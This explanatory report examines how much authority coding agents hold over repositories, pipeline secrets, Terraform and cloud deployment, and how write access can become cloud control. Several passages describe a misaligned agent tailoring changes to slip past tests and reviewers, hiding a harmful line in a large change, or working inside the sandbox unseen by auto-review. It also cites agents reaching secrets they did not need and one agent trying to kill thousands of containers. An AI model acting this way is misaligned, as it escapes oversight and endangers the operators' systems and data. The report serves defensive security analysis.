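# Coding agents with access to repositories, pipeline secrets and production deployment

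## How code reaches production and where a coding agent sits

Coding agents are AI systems that read and edit code, run commands and carry out multi-step software tasks. Well-known ones include Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and the Copilot agents from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where many software teams keep their code. Earlier AI coding tools suggested lines for a person to accept, while an agent acts on its own output. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, when asked to fix failing tests, might run the tests, read the errors, find and edit the source files and run the tests again, using each result to choose the next step.

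To do this, an agent needs at least the right to read and write files on some computer. Many agents also have the right to change code in a shared repository, use the credentials of the systems that build software, or put a change into a live service. Software teams designed these rights for people and simple scripts, mostly before agents existed, so this section first describes how code ordinarily reaches users.

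### One change, from edit to live service

Suppose a team runs an online shop and publishes its pricing code as a package that other shops install. A developer notices that the code rounds some totals the wrong way. The one-line fix goes through the steps below to reach customers, and the account and credential used change along the way.

| Step | Account that acts | Credential | What can stop the change |
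|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the line | Developer's account on their own computer | Computer login | File permissions |
| Commit (record the change in the project's history) | The same account | None; the version-control program Git reads a name and email from its settings | Little at this point; the shared repository may later reject an unsigned commit |
| Push (copy the commit to the shared repository) | Developer's GitHub account | SSH key or access token | Lack of write access; branch protection |
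| Pull request (propose the change to others) | Developer's GitHub account | Login or token | Failing automated tests |
| Review | A colleague's GitHub account | The colleague's login | The colleague's refusal |
| Merge into the main branch | Any account with write access | Login or token | Branch protection |
| Build | Pipeline job | Short-lived job token | A failing test or build step |
| Release the package | Pipeline job or a maintainer | Registry token | The registry's check of the token; an approval rule, if the team has one |
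| Deploy the shop | Pipeline job | Cloud credential | Environment rules |

This section uses GitHub's terms, and other code hosts have close equivalents. A CI/CD pipeline usually handles the steps from the build onwards. It is a set of automated jobs that test, build, release and deploy software when code changes. The instructions for those jobs are in workflow files, which are stored in the repository itself.

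Branch protection is the main check before the merge. A repository holds parallel lines of work, or branches, and the pipeline normally releases and deploys from one of them, often "main". Without a rule on that branch, anyone with write access can push to it directly. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a new rule only stops people from deleting the branch or force pushing to it, which overwrites its history. An administrator has to turn on any other requirement, such as approving reviews or passing tests.

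The settings leave gaps that a team may not notice. Administrators are exempt by default. A contributor can add commits to an approved pull request and merge it without another review, unless the team dismisses stale approvals or requires a new approval after the last push. A skipped test satisfies the rule just as a successful one does. GitHub notes that any person or program with write access can also set a test's status, unless the team accepts that status only from one specific app.

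A pipeline secret is a password, key or token that a pipeline job uses to reach another system. The job that deploys the shop needs one for the cloud account, and the job that publishes the pricing package may need one for the registry. Teams can store secrets for a whole organisation, for one repository or for one deployment environment. GitHub (2021) gives the example of a chat-bot token that an organisation might share among many repositories because it can only post status updates.

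Who can read these secrets is the important point for agents. GitHub warns that any user with write access to a repository has read access to all the secrets configured in it. Someone who can edit the workflow files can write a job that uses a secret, and that job can also copy it. GitHub hides secret values in job logs, but the filter mostly looks for the exact text, so a re-encoded value can still appear in the logs. GitHub explains that when an outsider proposes a change from a fork, a copy of the repository under another account, the resulting job runs without any of the secrets except its own token.

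That token is a separate credential that GitHub creates new for each job. It works only in the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job ends, or after at most six hours on GitHub's own machines. Its permissions depend on the settings. GitHub listed two defaults for release 3.7 of its server product, now an old release: a permissive one that let the token write to code, packages and deployments, and a restricted one that let it read code but not change it.

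Release goes through a package registry, from which other developers' tools download finished versions. The best known are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A registry checks that the uploader is authorized to publish the package, but it usually has no information about whether anyone reviewed the code. If the other shops' settings accept newer versions automatically, their next build will pull in the new pricing code. Unlike deployment, which reaches only one shop's customers, release can reach every shop that installs the package.

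A deployment environment is a named target, such as "production", with its own secrets and rules. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a team can list up to six people or teams as required reviewers, and one approval lets the job proceed. The job cannot read the environment's secrets until then, which is the main exception to the rule that anyone with write access can reach everything. By default, administrators can bypass the environment's rules, and a reviewer can approve a deployment they started themselves unless the team forbids it. A team can also restrict deployment to protected branches, but if the repository has none, every branch can deploy. GitHub does not offer required reviewers for private repositories on its Free, Pro and Team plans.

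### Where the agent sits

A coding agent in a developer's terminal or editor runs under the developer's own account. Anthropic says of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." If the developer has logged in to the code host, the cloud provider and the registry, the agent can push, deploy and publish with the same commands. The developer's credentials may allow far more than the task requires. GitHub notes that a personal SSH key gives read and write access to all of the person's own repositories and to those they can reach through an organisation. An agent fixing a rounding error may therefore be able to push to dozens of unrelated projects.

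Vendors limit agents in this setting in different ways. Claude Code now starts interactive terminal sessions in "auto" mode, where, Anthropic says, a separate classifier model reviews actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. In manual mode, the agent asks the user before it edits files or runs most commands, although an approved command can still write anywhere the user's account can. A sandbox limits that access by restricting commands at the operating system level, but the user has to turn it on. Claude Code also takes snapshots for undoing file edits, which do not cover databases or deployments.

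Codex is more restricted by default. On the developer's machine, its default settings block network access and let it write only inside the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The user can loosen these restrictions or remove both with a mode that OpenAI labels "danger-full-access".

**As a hosted service.** The agent works on the vendor's machines and, in the clearest cases, has its own identity, as GitHub's Copilot cloud agent does. GitHub lets this agent push to a single branch but not approve or merge a pull request. The person who asked for the work cannot approve it either, so a rule requiring one approval still brings in a second person. Pipeline jobs on the agent's pull request wait until someone with write access starts them, although a team can turn that wait off. The agent receives only the secrets that the team places in an environment reserved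 for it, not the repository's ordinary pipeline secrets, as described in Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*.

Other hosted agents handle secrets and access differently. OpenAI states that Codex's cloud version provides secrets while the machine installs its dependencies, removes them before the agent starts work, and then runs the agent offline by default. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the GitHub credential never enters the agent's machine. A proxy run by Anthropic attaches it to outgoing requests and blocks the agent from deleting branches or pushing tags, the version labels that many pipelines use to trigger publishing. The GitHub access that the user connected still determines which branches the session can change, so the session can bypass branch protection if that access can. A hosted agent may therefore have close to a person's authority even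 though it runs on a separate machine.

**As a job inside the pipeline.** A team can also run an agent as a job in the pipeline, started by a comment, a new pull request or a timer. The sample workflow in Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* gives the job write access to code, pull requests and issues, and takes an API key from the repository's secrets. The GitHub app it uses requests broader permissions because other Claude features use the same app. These include write access to workflow files, and GitHub does not let the owner accept only some of them. For organisations that want to grant fewer permissions, Anthropic suggests a custom app with three.

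By default, only a person with write access can start this agent from an issue or pull request. An agent that runs on a timer with a plain-text prompt has no shell access unless the workflow's author grants it. Beyond that, what the agent can access depends on how the team wrote the workflow and which secrets are available to its job. GitHub warns that jobs in the same workflow can interfere with each other, and that a single compromised component can expose every secret in the repository. The warning is about third-party components, but an agent with shell access runs in the same environment.

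### Granted access, found credentials and exploits

An agent, such as one fixing the rounding error, can get access to change a system in three ways. The first is granted access, meaning rights that an operator gave on purpose or by letting the agent run with a person's credentials. The agent has this kind of access when it pushes its fix to main with the developer's SSH key. The second is a found credential, a key or token that the agent came across and that nobody gave it for the task. For example, while looking for a configuration value, the agent might open a forgotten file, see a working cloud key and use it to change the live database. The third is an exploit, the use of a flaw in software or configuration to gain access that nobody granted. For example, the agent might gain rights in the pipeline by giving a pull request a title that a badly written workflow runs as a command.

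Granted access and exploits can be harder to tell apart in practice. An agent with write access might edit a workflow file so that a job gives it a production password. The operator may not have intended the agent to have that password, but the platform worked as designed, and GitHub warns its customers that write access allows this. This is most accurately described as granted access whose extent the operator had not understood. It would be an exploit if the agent had used a flaw to get past a branch rule or an approval gate.

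*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026), a preprint, semi-formally models an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T its tools, E the environment in which the tools run and P the agent's authority. Risk arises when the agent has more authority than its task requires and its tools let it act on the excess. The model assumes that the infrastructure works correctly, so it excludes software flaws. In one scenario, an agent runs in a sandbox that holds no production credentials, but it can start pipeline jobs that do hold them. The agent can then use those jobs to reach systems it cannot access directly, which Goel calls privilege amplification.

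Goel also ran a small experiment with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, running each scenario ten times before adding any defences. In one scenario, the agent used a command shell in 40% of runs, although reading and writing files would have been enough. In another, it accessed secrets held in its environment in every run. Goel designed the scenarios to bring these risks out, so the rates are weak evidence about real repositories, but the results show that an agent can use more authority than its task requires without attacking anything.

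The phrase "without any exploit" matters because flaws and granted access need different remedies. A vendor can patch a flaw, and a scanner can search for it. A deploy right that works as intended can't be patched, so the operator can only narrow it or require a second person's approval. Finding a new flaw also takes skill that evaluators can test for, but a model that would fail every such test can still run a deploy command. Found credentials fall in between. They involve no flaw, because the receiving system accepts them as valid, but no operator chose to hand them over, and how often an agent would find them has to be measured. A claim about granted access alone is therefore stricter, and including found credentials can only widen it.

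### Error, steering and misalignment

An agent can do harm with the same right for different reasons. It may make a mistake, such as deploying to production when the developer meant a test system. An outsider may steer it through prompt injection, which is text placed where the agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Or the agent may be a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and may use its rights to pursue them.

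Vendors already design for some of this. GitHub says the firewall around its hosted agent guards against both "surprising behavior from Copilot" and malicious instructions given to it. The first phrase is broad enough to cover both misalignment and ordinary mistakes. Goel assumes that agents are "benign but fallible", which includes agents that make mistakes or are steered by someone else, but not agents that pursue aims of their own.

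The checks along the path do not work equally well against mistakes, steering by outsiders and misalignment. Tests and reviews catch many mistakes because mistakes are not designed to evade them. Allowing only trusted users to start an agent and filtering hidden text out of its input make it harder for outsiders to steer it. Neither measure addresses a misaligned agent, which can act without an outsider's influence. Such an agent could write its change to suit the tests and the reviewer, and submit it when scrutiny is light. Withholding credentials and requiring an approval that only someone else can give would still constrain it, because these limits hold whatever the agent intends.

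How far a change travels, however, depends on the access right used to make it and hardly at all on the reason for it. If the pricing package is published with a harmful line in it, the other shops install that line whether it was a mistake or sabotage. An accident can therefore be good evidence of how far a change can travel, even though it tells us nothing about intent.

### The question and the evidence

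A supply-chain chokepoint is a place in software production from which one change reaches many downstream users. The question is whether operators already give coding agents enough rights at such places for a single change to spread widely without an exploit. Answering it requires looking at both an agent's rights and how widely the software is used, since an agent might hold strong rights over a service that few people use, or work on a very widely installed package without the right to release it.

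Vendors' documentation establishes what an agent can do under given settings, and usage data can show how many organisations choose those settings, but neither shows that anything went wrong. An analysis of pipeline design can show how one permission could lead to another, for instance from write access to control of a cloud account, but not how many repositories have that route. Counts of leaked credentials help estimate how often an agent might find a key, but they don't show whether an agent has used one.

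Incident reports show that a kind of harm can happen outside the laboratory. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because they come only from organisations that noticed a problem and chose to publish it. Reports of mistakes and outside attacks are also only indirect evidence about misalignment. Experiments are the most direct way to study misalignment, because they can put an agent in a situation where misuse is possible and count what it does, though the setting is artificial. When an agent works under a human's account, audit records determine whether anyone can later tell its actions from that person's.

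Cases in which an agent sent a bad change out through a trusted channel are still too rare to provide much evidence, but past supply-chain compromises include such changes made by people. In those cases, it is possible to count the systems that received the change and, separately, the usually smaller number that were harmed. Many of the people responsible first had to gain the access that an operator may now give an agent at the start of a task.

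## What access organisations give coding agents

Vendors ship coding agents with default limits, which users then loosen or tighten. Product documentation describes these defaults in detail, but the main evidence of what users do with them is usage data that vendors choose to publish.

### Documented defaults

The table compares the default settings of three agents: GitHub's hosted agent, and Claude Code and Codex running on a developer's own computer.

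| Agent | Branches it can push to | Credentials it can read | Merging | Deploying | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | One | Those a team places in the agent's own environment | Cannot merge | Pipeline jobs wait for a person | Firewall with a list of allowed hosts |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Any branch of the current repository, subject to branch protection | Key files in the project, and other files the user can read | Blocked if no human approved the pull request | Blocked unless the user specifically asks for it | Read-only requests allowed; a classifier reviews other commands |
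| Codex, default sandbox | None without approval | Files anywhere on the computer | Needs approval | Needs approval | Off |

GitHub's agent has the tightest limits on where its code can go. It cannot run `git push` itself or mark its own pull request as ready for review. Its network limits are easier to remove. GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* warns that turning the firewall off lets the agent connect to any host. Since April 2026, an organisation's administrators have been able to choose one firewall setting for all their repositories, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), but by default each repository still has its own setting.

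Teams can also set this agent to start work on a schedule or in response to an event. GitHub attributes the work to the person who created the automation and does not let them approve the result. Pipeline jobs still wait as usual before they run.

A classifier applies most of Claude Code's limits case by case. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it blocks production deployments, force pushes and the merging of pull requests that no human has approved. It also stops the agent from approving its own pull requests or disabling pipeline checks. However, the agent may push to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the default branch. If the team has not protected that branch, the agent can therefore push unreviewed commits straight to it, and those commits will be deployed if the pipeline automatically deploys changes to that branch.

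According to Anthropic's *Auto mode config*, the classifier separately judges pushes to non-default branches whose names mark them as deployment targets, such as "production" or "release". An organisation can also describe its deployment targets to the classifier, or add a rule that requires a person to approve every push. The rule matches the text of the command, so a push written in a slightly different form gets past it. For teams that need stricter control, Anthropic suggests a script that inspects the whole command.

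Auto mode lets the agent read `.env` files, where projects often keep passwords and keys, and send each credential to the service it belongs to. The classifier blocks the agent from printing a live credential, requesting a cloud machine's own credentials from that machine, or committing a workflow file that would send a secret somewhere new. The last rule makes it harder for an agent with write access to extract pipeline secrets, but it depends on the classifier detecting what the workflow would do.

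Users can clear many of these blocks by naming the exact action they want. They can also add restrictions in conversation, such as "don't push", but Anthropic notes that these can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. An organisation that wants a fixed limit has to write a deny rule, which applies in every mode. A developer's personal exception can override the organisation's ordinary classifier rules.

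According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex's default sandbox blocks network access and makes the folder that holds the project's Git history read-only. The agent therefore needs approval to commit and again to push. It also needs approval to release a package or deploy to a cloud account, because both require the network. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), a practitioner's blog post, reports that these defaults were still in place at the end of August. Its table of sandbox modes lists package publishing as a typical use of the unrestricted mode. A developer who wants Codex to handle releases therefore has a reason to remove the sandbox altogether, which gives the agent far more access than releases require.

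As of July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, a cloud session of Claude Code could push only to its current working branch and reach only listed hosts, including package registries and GitHub. But an agent can sometimes cause a deployment without pushing anything. Some teams use tools that deploy infrastructure when someone writes a certain comment on a pull request. Claude's optional "auto-fix" feature replies to review comments through the user's GitHub account. In *Claude Code on the web*, Anthropic warns that a reply can trigger such a tool and advises teams to consider turning auto-fix off in repositories that use these tools.

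### How users change the settings

The most detailed figures on how people use permission prompts come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users approved 97% of the prompts that asked permission for a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task. Anthropic concludes that many users approve prompts by reflex. It also grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so careful users would also approve most of them. We can't tell from the 97% figure alone how much each explanation contributes.

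Settings files give firmer evidence because a user has to decide to change them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a shell allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can put almost any action into a Python script.

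Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Nearly half of active users had in effect turned off the shell prompt in the first case, and about a quarter in the second. Anthropic also says the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at least once either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. It also found that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off, though a small group of heavy users could account for many of those sessions.

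Some of OpenAI's own staff appear to have the same habits. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". They also found a configuration file that always allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex without a sandbox or approvals.

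All of these figures are self-reported, and outsiders cannot check them. They are still useful because Anthropic had some commercial reason not to publish evidence that users bypass its safeguards, although it also had a replacement to promote. The larger limitation is that the figures show that people often give up the chance to stop an agent's actions, but not which systems the agent's credentials let it reach. An agent that runs without permission prompts may have no way to affect production if it is on a laptop with no cloud login, while an agent that asks before every command may be working under an administrator's account.

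### Automated approval becomes the default

Vendors have responded by letting a second model approve actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature on 24 March as a research preview for Team customers, and Anthropic made it generally available on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans, while Enterprise customers and those using Claude through a cloud provider still had to opt in. Anthropic based the change partly on a study of 1,053 paid testers, in which the second model caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

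Anthropic has since extended the auto mode default to terminal sessions on every plan and cloud provider, and to sessions in the VS Code editor, starting with version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. On 22 October it announced that most other Claude apps would follow the next week on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Manual approval remains the default for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, and for non-interactive runs, such as those a team might put in a pipeline. In non-interactive runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance.

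A change of default mostly affects people who had never chosen a setting. Users who had already chosen another mode, including one that skips permission checks, keep it, although Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules, including those for any Python command, but they apply again when the user leaves it. The June figures predate the switch, so the share of sessions that start without checks may have changed considerably since then.

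OpenAI offers a similar feature in Codex called Auto-review, but a person is still the default approver. According to OpenAI, Auto-review changes only the approver and leaves the sandbox the same. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI made the feature easier to turn on by adding a command-line option.

By April, Auto-review accounted for most Codex Desktop use within OpenAI, measured in tokens, the units of text a model processes. Trębacz and colleagues use an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions to show how it works. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Under manual approval, Codex would have had to stop and ask someone to approve all 720.

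The effect on the agent's practical access is mixed. The reviewing model applies a written policy to every action it receives, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. But the agent can now take many actions outside its sandbox that no person has seen, in sessions that last for hours. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

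Some of the agent's work also bypasses the reviewing model. Claude Code automatically approves most file edits inside the working directory, and Codex does the same inside its sandbox. Source code is usually in those places, so a harmful line in a source file would reach the reviewing model only when the agent tried to push it, if at all.

This matters more when an AI is misaligned than when it makes an ordinary mistake. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model hides its intentions. Such a model could make its request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions. Anthropic does not claim that auto mode removes the risk either, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

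### How much of the work agents do

People often measure agents' influence by how much code they produce, but they can easily confuse three counts: the share of code an agent wrote, the number of its changes that a team merged, and the number of its changes that reached the main branch or a release without a person's approval. The third bears most directly on access, because a company could have agents write nearly all its code while people still reviewed every change.

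Published figures mostly describe activity. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. The comparison is self-reported, and early adopters may already have been more productive. It also doesn't show who approved the changes.

*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) cites a more than fivefold rise in weekly Codex users in the first half of 2026, with the fastest adoption among non-developers. Non-developers may be less able to judge what an agent proposes to do with their credentials.

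Some customers use coding agents heavily. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that an agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, had started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December, or roughly ten a day. Because the Nuro agent submitted its work as pull requests, someone can still review it before it goes live. Such use puts pressure on reviewers, who receive more changes than before and did not watch the agent make them.

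### Production access

Some agents do work with production systems. Vorwerck quotes another Gusto engineer, Chad Kunsman, who uses Claude Code on live infrastructure, including Amazon's cloud and Terraform, a tool that creates cloud systems from files. For that work he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, all 550 employees have Claude Code, with connections to core systems such as customer records and the data warehouse. Anthropic published both accounts to promote auto mode, so they are evidence that some companies grant such access, but not of how many do.

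Anthropic describes a similar session from its own experience, in which an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of processors from running training jobs. The attempt suggests that a single command in the agent's environment could affect a large shared system. However, the classifier blocked the attempt before execution, so it is unclear whether the agent's permissions would have let every command succeed. In some customer sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found harm that it compares in severity to deleting rows from a production database. Those sessions were not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate for all users.

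*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies on the security of AI-assisted development. It reports that agents often need write access to repositories and a connection to the pipeline, and that "in some deployments" they can reach cloud infrastructure and production services. It does not count how many organisations give agents this access.

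Jha and colleagues sort agents into six levels of autonomy, from L0 for tools that complete a line of code to L5 for agents that start work on their own. At L3, a person approves individual commands or risky steps. At L4, the person approves only the finished result, such as a pull request or a deployed application, and the agent's actions can reach shared infrastructure and production. The levels describe how someone uses an agent, so the same product can be at L2 in one team and L4 in another. A product's customer count is therefore a poor guide to how many agents work at L4.

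General surveys of AI adoption do not measure what access organisations give coding agents. Gore cites figures in which 88% of organisations had adopted AI in 2025 and 62% named security and risk as a barrier to expanding their use of agents. An organisation could belong to both groups whether its agents had deploy rights or only suggested code. Gore also treats an agent that may take any action as a realistic starting point for organisations without security controls. This assumption is reasonable for the paper's tests, which compare security controls, but it is not evidence of how companies set up their agents.

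A survey that did cover production access would need careful wording. "Access to production" could mean reading logs, running a deployment that a person has approved, or deploying at any time without approval. A company might answer yes because one team is running a trial. The security manager who fills in the form may not know which credentials are on developers' laptops, and an agent running in a terminal can use those credentials even if nobody has registered it as an agent.

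Surveys by security vendors have a further problem, because the sponsor often sells a product that controls agents' access and may draw its sample from customers or contacts who already worry about the subject. Such a survey can show that some organisations know of agents with production access and are concerned about it. It cannot reliably estimate the share of all organisations that have such agents, or verify that the rights respondents describe match those their systems grant.

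### Missing figures on release and deploy rights

None of these sources shows how many coding agents can publish a software release or deploy to a live service, how many of those could do so without a second person's approval, or how many users would receive the result.

The companies that run these systems have some of the data on what access organisations give coding agents. GitHub could count the repositories where teams let pipeline jobs run on its agent's work without a person's approval. Anthropic could count how often auto mode allows a push to a default branch, though it might not know whether the push led to a deployment. Package registries and cloud providers record the credential used for a release or deployment, but if an agent used a developer's own credential, their records may show only the developer.

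## How write access to a repository can become control of cloud systems

Some agents control cloud systems indirectly, so even a complete count of agents with deploy rights would miss them. Many companies keep files in a repository that describe their servers, databases and access permissions, and a pipeline changes the real systems to match. An agent that can edit those files can change who can read the company's data, even if it never holds a cloud password.

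### From a file to a running system

Engineers call this practice infrastructure as code. One of the best-known tools for it is Terraform, from the company HashiCorp. It works in four steps:

1. A developer or an agent writes the declared state, a description of everything that should exist, such as one network, two servers and a database.
2. The plan command compares this description with what already exists in the cloud and lists the changes that would make the two match.
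3. The apply command makes those changes by sending requests to the cloud provider.
4. Terraform updates its state file, a record that links each item in the description to a real system.

The same process also deletes resources. If someone removes the lines that describe a database, the next apply deletes the database. According to HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform*, the destroy command has the same effect as deleting every item from the description and then running apply.

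By default, `terraform apply` makes a new plan and asks the user to confirm it, but an automated pipeline has no user to do so. The team can either save the plan, have someone review it and apply exactly that plan, or tell Terraform to skip the confirmation. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends skipping it only for non-critical infrastructure.

HashiCorp's *Manage sensitive data in your configuration* warns that Terraform state and plan files can contain database passwords and access tokens, and that Terraform keeps the state in plain text when a developer runs it locally. An agent that opened such a file on a laptop could obtain any credentials it contains. Teams that use a pipeline normally keep the state in shared storage, which the pipeline must be able to read.

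The pipeline also needs an identity that the cloud provider recognises to make changes, usually a role, which is a set of permissions that a job takes on while it runs. Terraform can do only what the role permits, so if the files describe networks, databases and permissions, the role must be able to create, change and delete all of them. The right to change permissions is the most powerful, because whoever has it can often grant more rights to other identities or to the role itself.

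A developer working on an online shop's pricing code needs none of these rights. Many teams withhold them from individual developers because changes that go through the pipeline leave a record and can be held for review. As a result, the pipeline's role often has broader rights than any one developer's account, and anyone who can decide what the pipeline applies can use those rights.

### Access during the plan step

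Letting anyone run a Terraform plan is risky, even though a plan is not supposed to change anything in the cloud. HashiCorp's *Security model* for its hosted service, HCP Terraform, explains that Terraform's configuration files can make it run arbitrary code during the plan as well as the apply, with full access to the project's variables and state. HashiCorp therefore treats permission to plan as equivalent to permission to write. The code can read even variables marked as sensitive, which Terraform hides on the screen.

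A commit to a connected repository automatically starts a plan. A pull request also starts one by default, unless it comes from a fork. HashiCorp does not check who made the commit, and describes the files as "inherently trusted". An agent with write access could therefore expose the project's credentials before anyone reviews its change.

GitHub guards against a similar problem by making pipeline jobs on its cloud agent's pull requests wait for a person's approval by default. This safeguard covers GitHub's own pipeline, but HCP Terraform starts plans through a separate connection to the repository, so those plans may run without approval. A team can turn off HCP Terraform's automatic plans for pull requests.

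It can also use separate credentials. HashiCorp notes that a plan generally needs only read access, and that some organisations give the plan step a limited credential and keep a stronger one for the apply step. Code that runs during a plan then can't use the limited credential to change cloud systems, though it may still be able to read passwords in the state.

### Stored keys and trust rules

A pipeline job has to prove to the cloud provider that it may use the role. In the older method, an administrator creates a key in the cloud account and saves it as a pipeline secret. The key works until someone revokes it, and a person or agent with write access to the repository can usually obtain it.

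Federation through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another, removes the need for a stored key. GitHub gives the job a signed statement with details including its repository, its workflow and the account that started it. The job sends this to the cloud provider, which checks the signature and compares the contents with a trust rule attached to the role. If both checks pass, the provider issues a short-lived credential. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) describes this method as widely adopted.

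The trust rule usually checks the statement's "subject", a line of text such as `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/main`, which names an organisation, a repository and a branch. The table shows how the rule's wording determines which jobs qualify. It is based on GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* and vendors' guides.

| What the trust rule requires | Jobs that can take the role |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | Jobs in any GitHub repository, including strangers' |
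| The organisation | Jobs in any of the organisation's repositories |
| The repository | Any workflow on any branch of that repository |
| The repository and a branch | Jobs that run from that branch |
| The repository and a deployment environment | Jobs that name the environment, from any branch its settings allow |
| One named reusable workflow | Jobs that use that workflow |

*Weak GitHub OIDC Claim Verification*, by the security vendor BoostSecurity, explains that under an organisation-wide rule, any member with write access to one repository can run a workflow that takes the role. An agent working on the company's least important repository could therefore take the same role as the team that runs the company's main service. A rule that names a single repository is narrower but has a similar weakness. *Hardening AWS OIDC*, a guide from Terrateam, which sells infrastructure automation,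 warns that a workflow added or edited in a pull request could take the role.

When a job names a deployment environment, GitHub puts the environment's name in the token's subject in place of the branch. A trust rule that checks only for that repository and the "production" environment therefore doesn't check the branch, so the environment's own settings have to restrict it. If those settings allow every branch and require no reviewer, a job on an unreviewed branch can assume the role.

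Federation gives pipeline jobs credentials that soon expire, which makes a stolen one less useful. It protects much less against a harmful change that the pipeline itself applies, because the job has all of the role's permissions while it runs.

### A small edit to a permissions file

Suppose an agent is working on the online shop, and the pricing service needs to read a new file of exchange rates. A permissions file in the repository lists the storage that the service may use. The agent should add read access to one location, but instead it adds a pattern that grants read and write access to all of the company's storage. This might be a careless shortcut, the effect of a prompt injection or a deliberate step by a misaligned AI.

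In a loosely configured repository, the main branch is unprotected, the pipeline automatically applies every change on that branch, and the pipeline's role has administrator rights. The agent pushes the edit straight to main without a review. A few minutes later, the pipeline job takes the role and applies the change. The agent still has no cloud credential, but the pricing service can now read and alter customer records. The agent can edit that service's code, so its next change will run with the new access. Every component has worked as configured, and the agent has in effect gained control of the company's stored data.

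Teams often define a role's trust rules, which control who can assume it, in the same files as its other permissions. A small edit to these rules could let another repository assume the pipeline's role, and that access might remain after the agent lost its rights to the original repository.

Now suppose the team has protected the main branch, requires a separate person to approve each deployment, and has given the pipeline a narrow role that can update the pricing service but not change permissions. The trust rule accepts only jobs that name the production environment, and that environment accepts only jobs from the main branch. The agent has to open a pull request, where a reviewer may notice that the change grants access to everything when the request was for one file. If the reviewer misses it, the person who approves the deployment can still see the new permission in the plan and refuse.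 If both people approve it, the cloud provider rejects the change because the pipeline's role can't change permissions.

The two reviews depend on someone noticing the problem, and an agent that wanted to get past them could hide the line in a large change. The limit on the role works even if nobody notices. However, permissions sometimes need to change, so some other identity must be able to change them. The team can give that power to a separate pipeline whose files only a few people, and no ordinary agents, can edit.

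### Privilege amplification past a sandbox

A sandbox around the agent does not prevent the privilege amplification that Goel describes, because pipeline jobs run outside the sandbox. The agent may also be able to read tokens in job logs, and it may bypass the usual deployment approvals by starting one job after another. In one of Goel's experimental scenarios, pipeline scripts sent secrets out, and the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs without defences. This result, like Goel's others, doesn't show how many real pipelines are similarly exposed.

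For write access to a repository to become control of cloud systems, the agent must be able to influence what a pipeline job does, and the job must have rights that the agent lacks. Codex's default sandbox usually prevents that influence, because the agent cannot commit or push without approval. A hosted agent has to push its work somewhere to be useful, so its safety depends more on the rights of the jobs that run on its branch. The agent gains little from jobs that have only a limited, read-only credential. But if a job can assume an administrator role, the sandbox does little to protect the cloud account, even though it protects the machine the agent runs on.

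According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), HashiCorp now promotes HCP Terraform as a way for agents to write Terraform files, open changes and start runs on their own, while the service provides policy and audit controls. HashiCorp says every change by an agent goes through a plan and is applied only after it passes these controls, which block any change that breaks a mandatory policy.

These controls come between the plan and the apply, so they can catch a bad permission before it takes effect. But by then the plan has already run with access to the project's variables and state. HashiCorp's security documentation also describes policy checks as guardrails and "not a security boundary", because HashiCorp did not design them to stop malicious users. They are therefore better suited to catching an agent's mistakes than to containing a misaligned agent.

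### What an approval covers

Deployment approvals also have gaps. Teams have been able to stop reviewers from approving their own deployments only since October 2023, according to GitHub's *Actions* (2023). This option matters more with agents, because an agent running under a reviewer's account might otherwise start a deployment and approve it. Approvals also give less protection when pipeline jobs run on machines the company provides. GitHub warns that these jobs don't run in an isolated container, even if they use environments.

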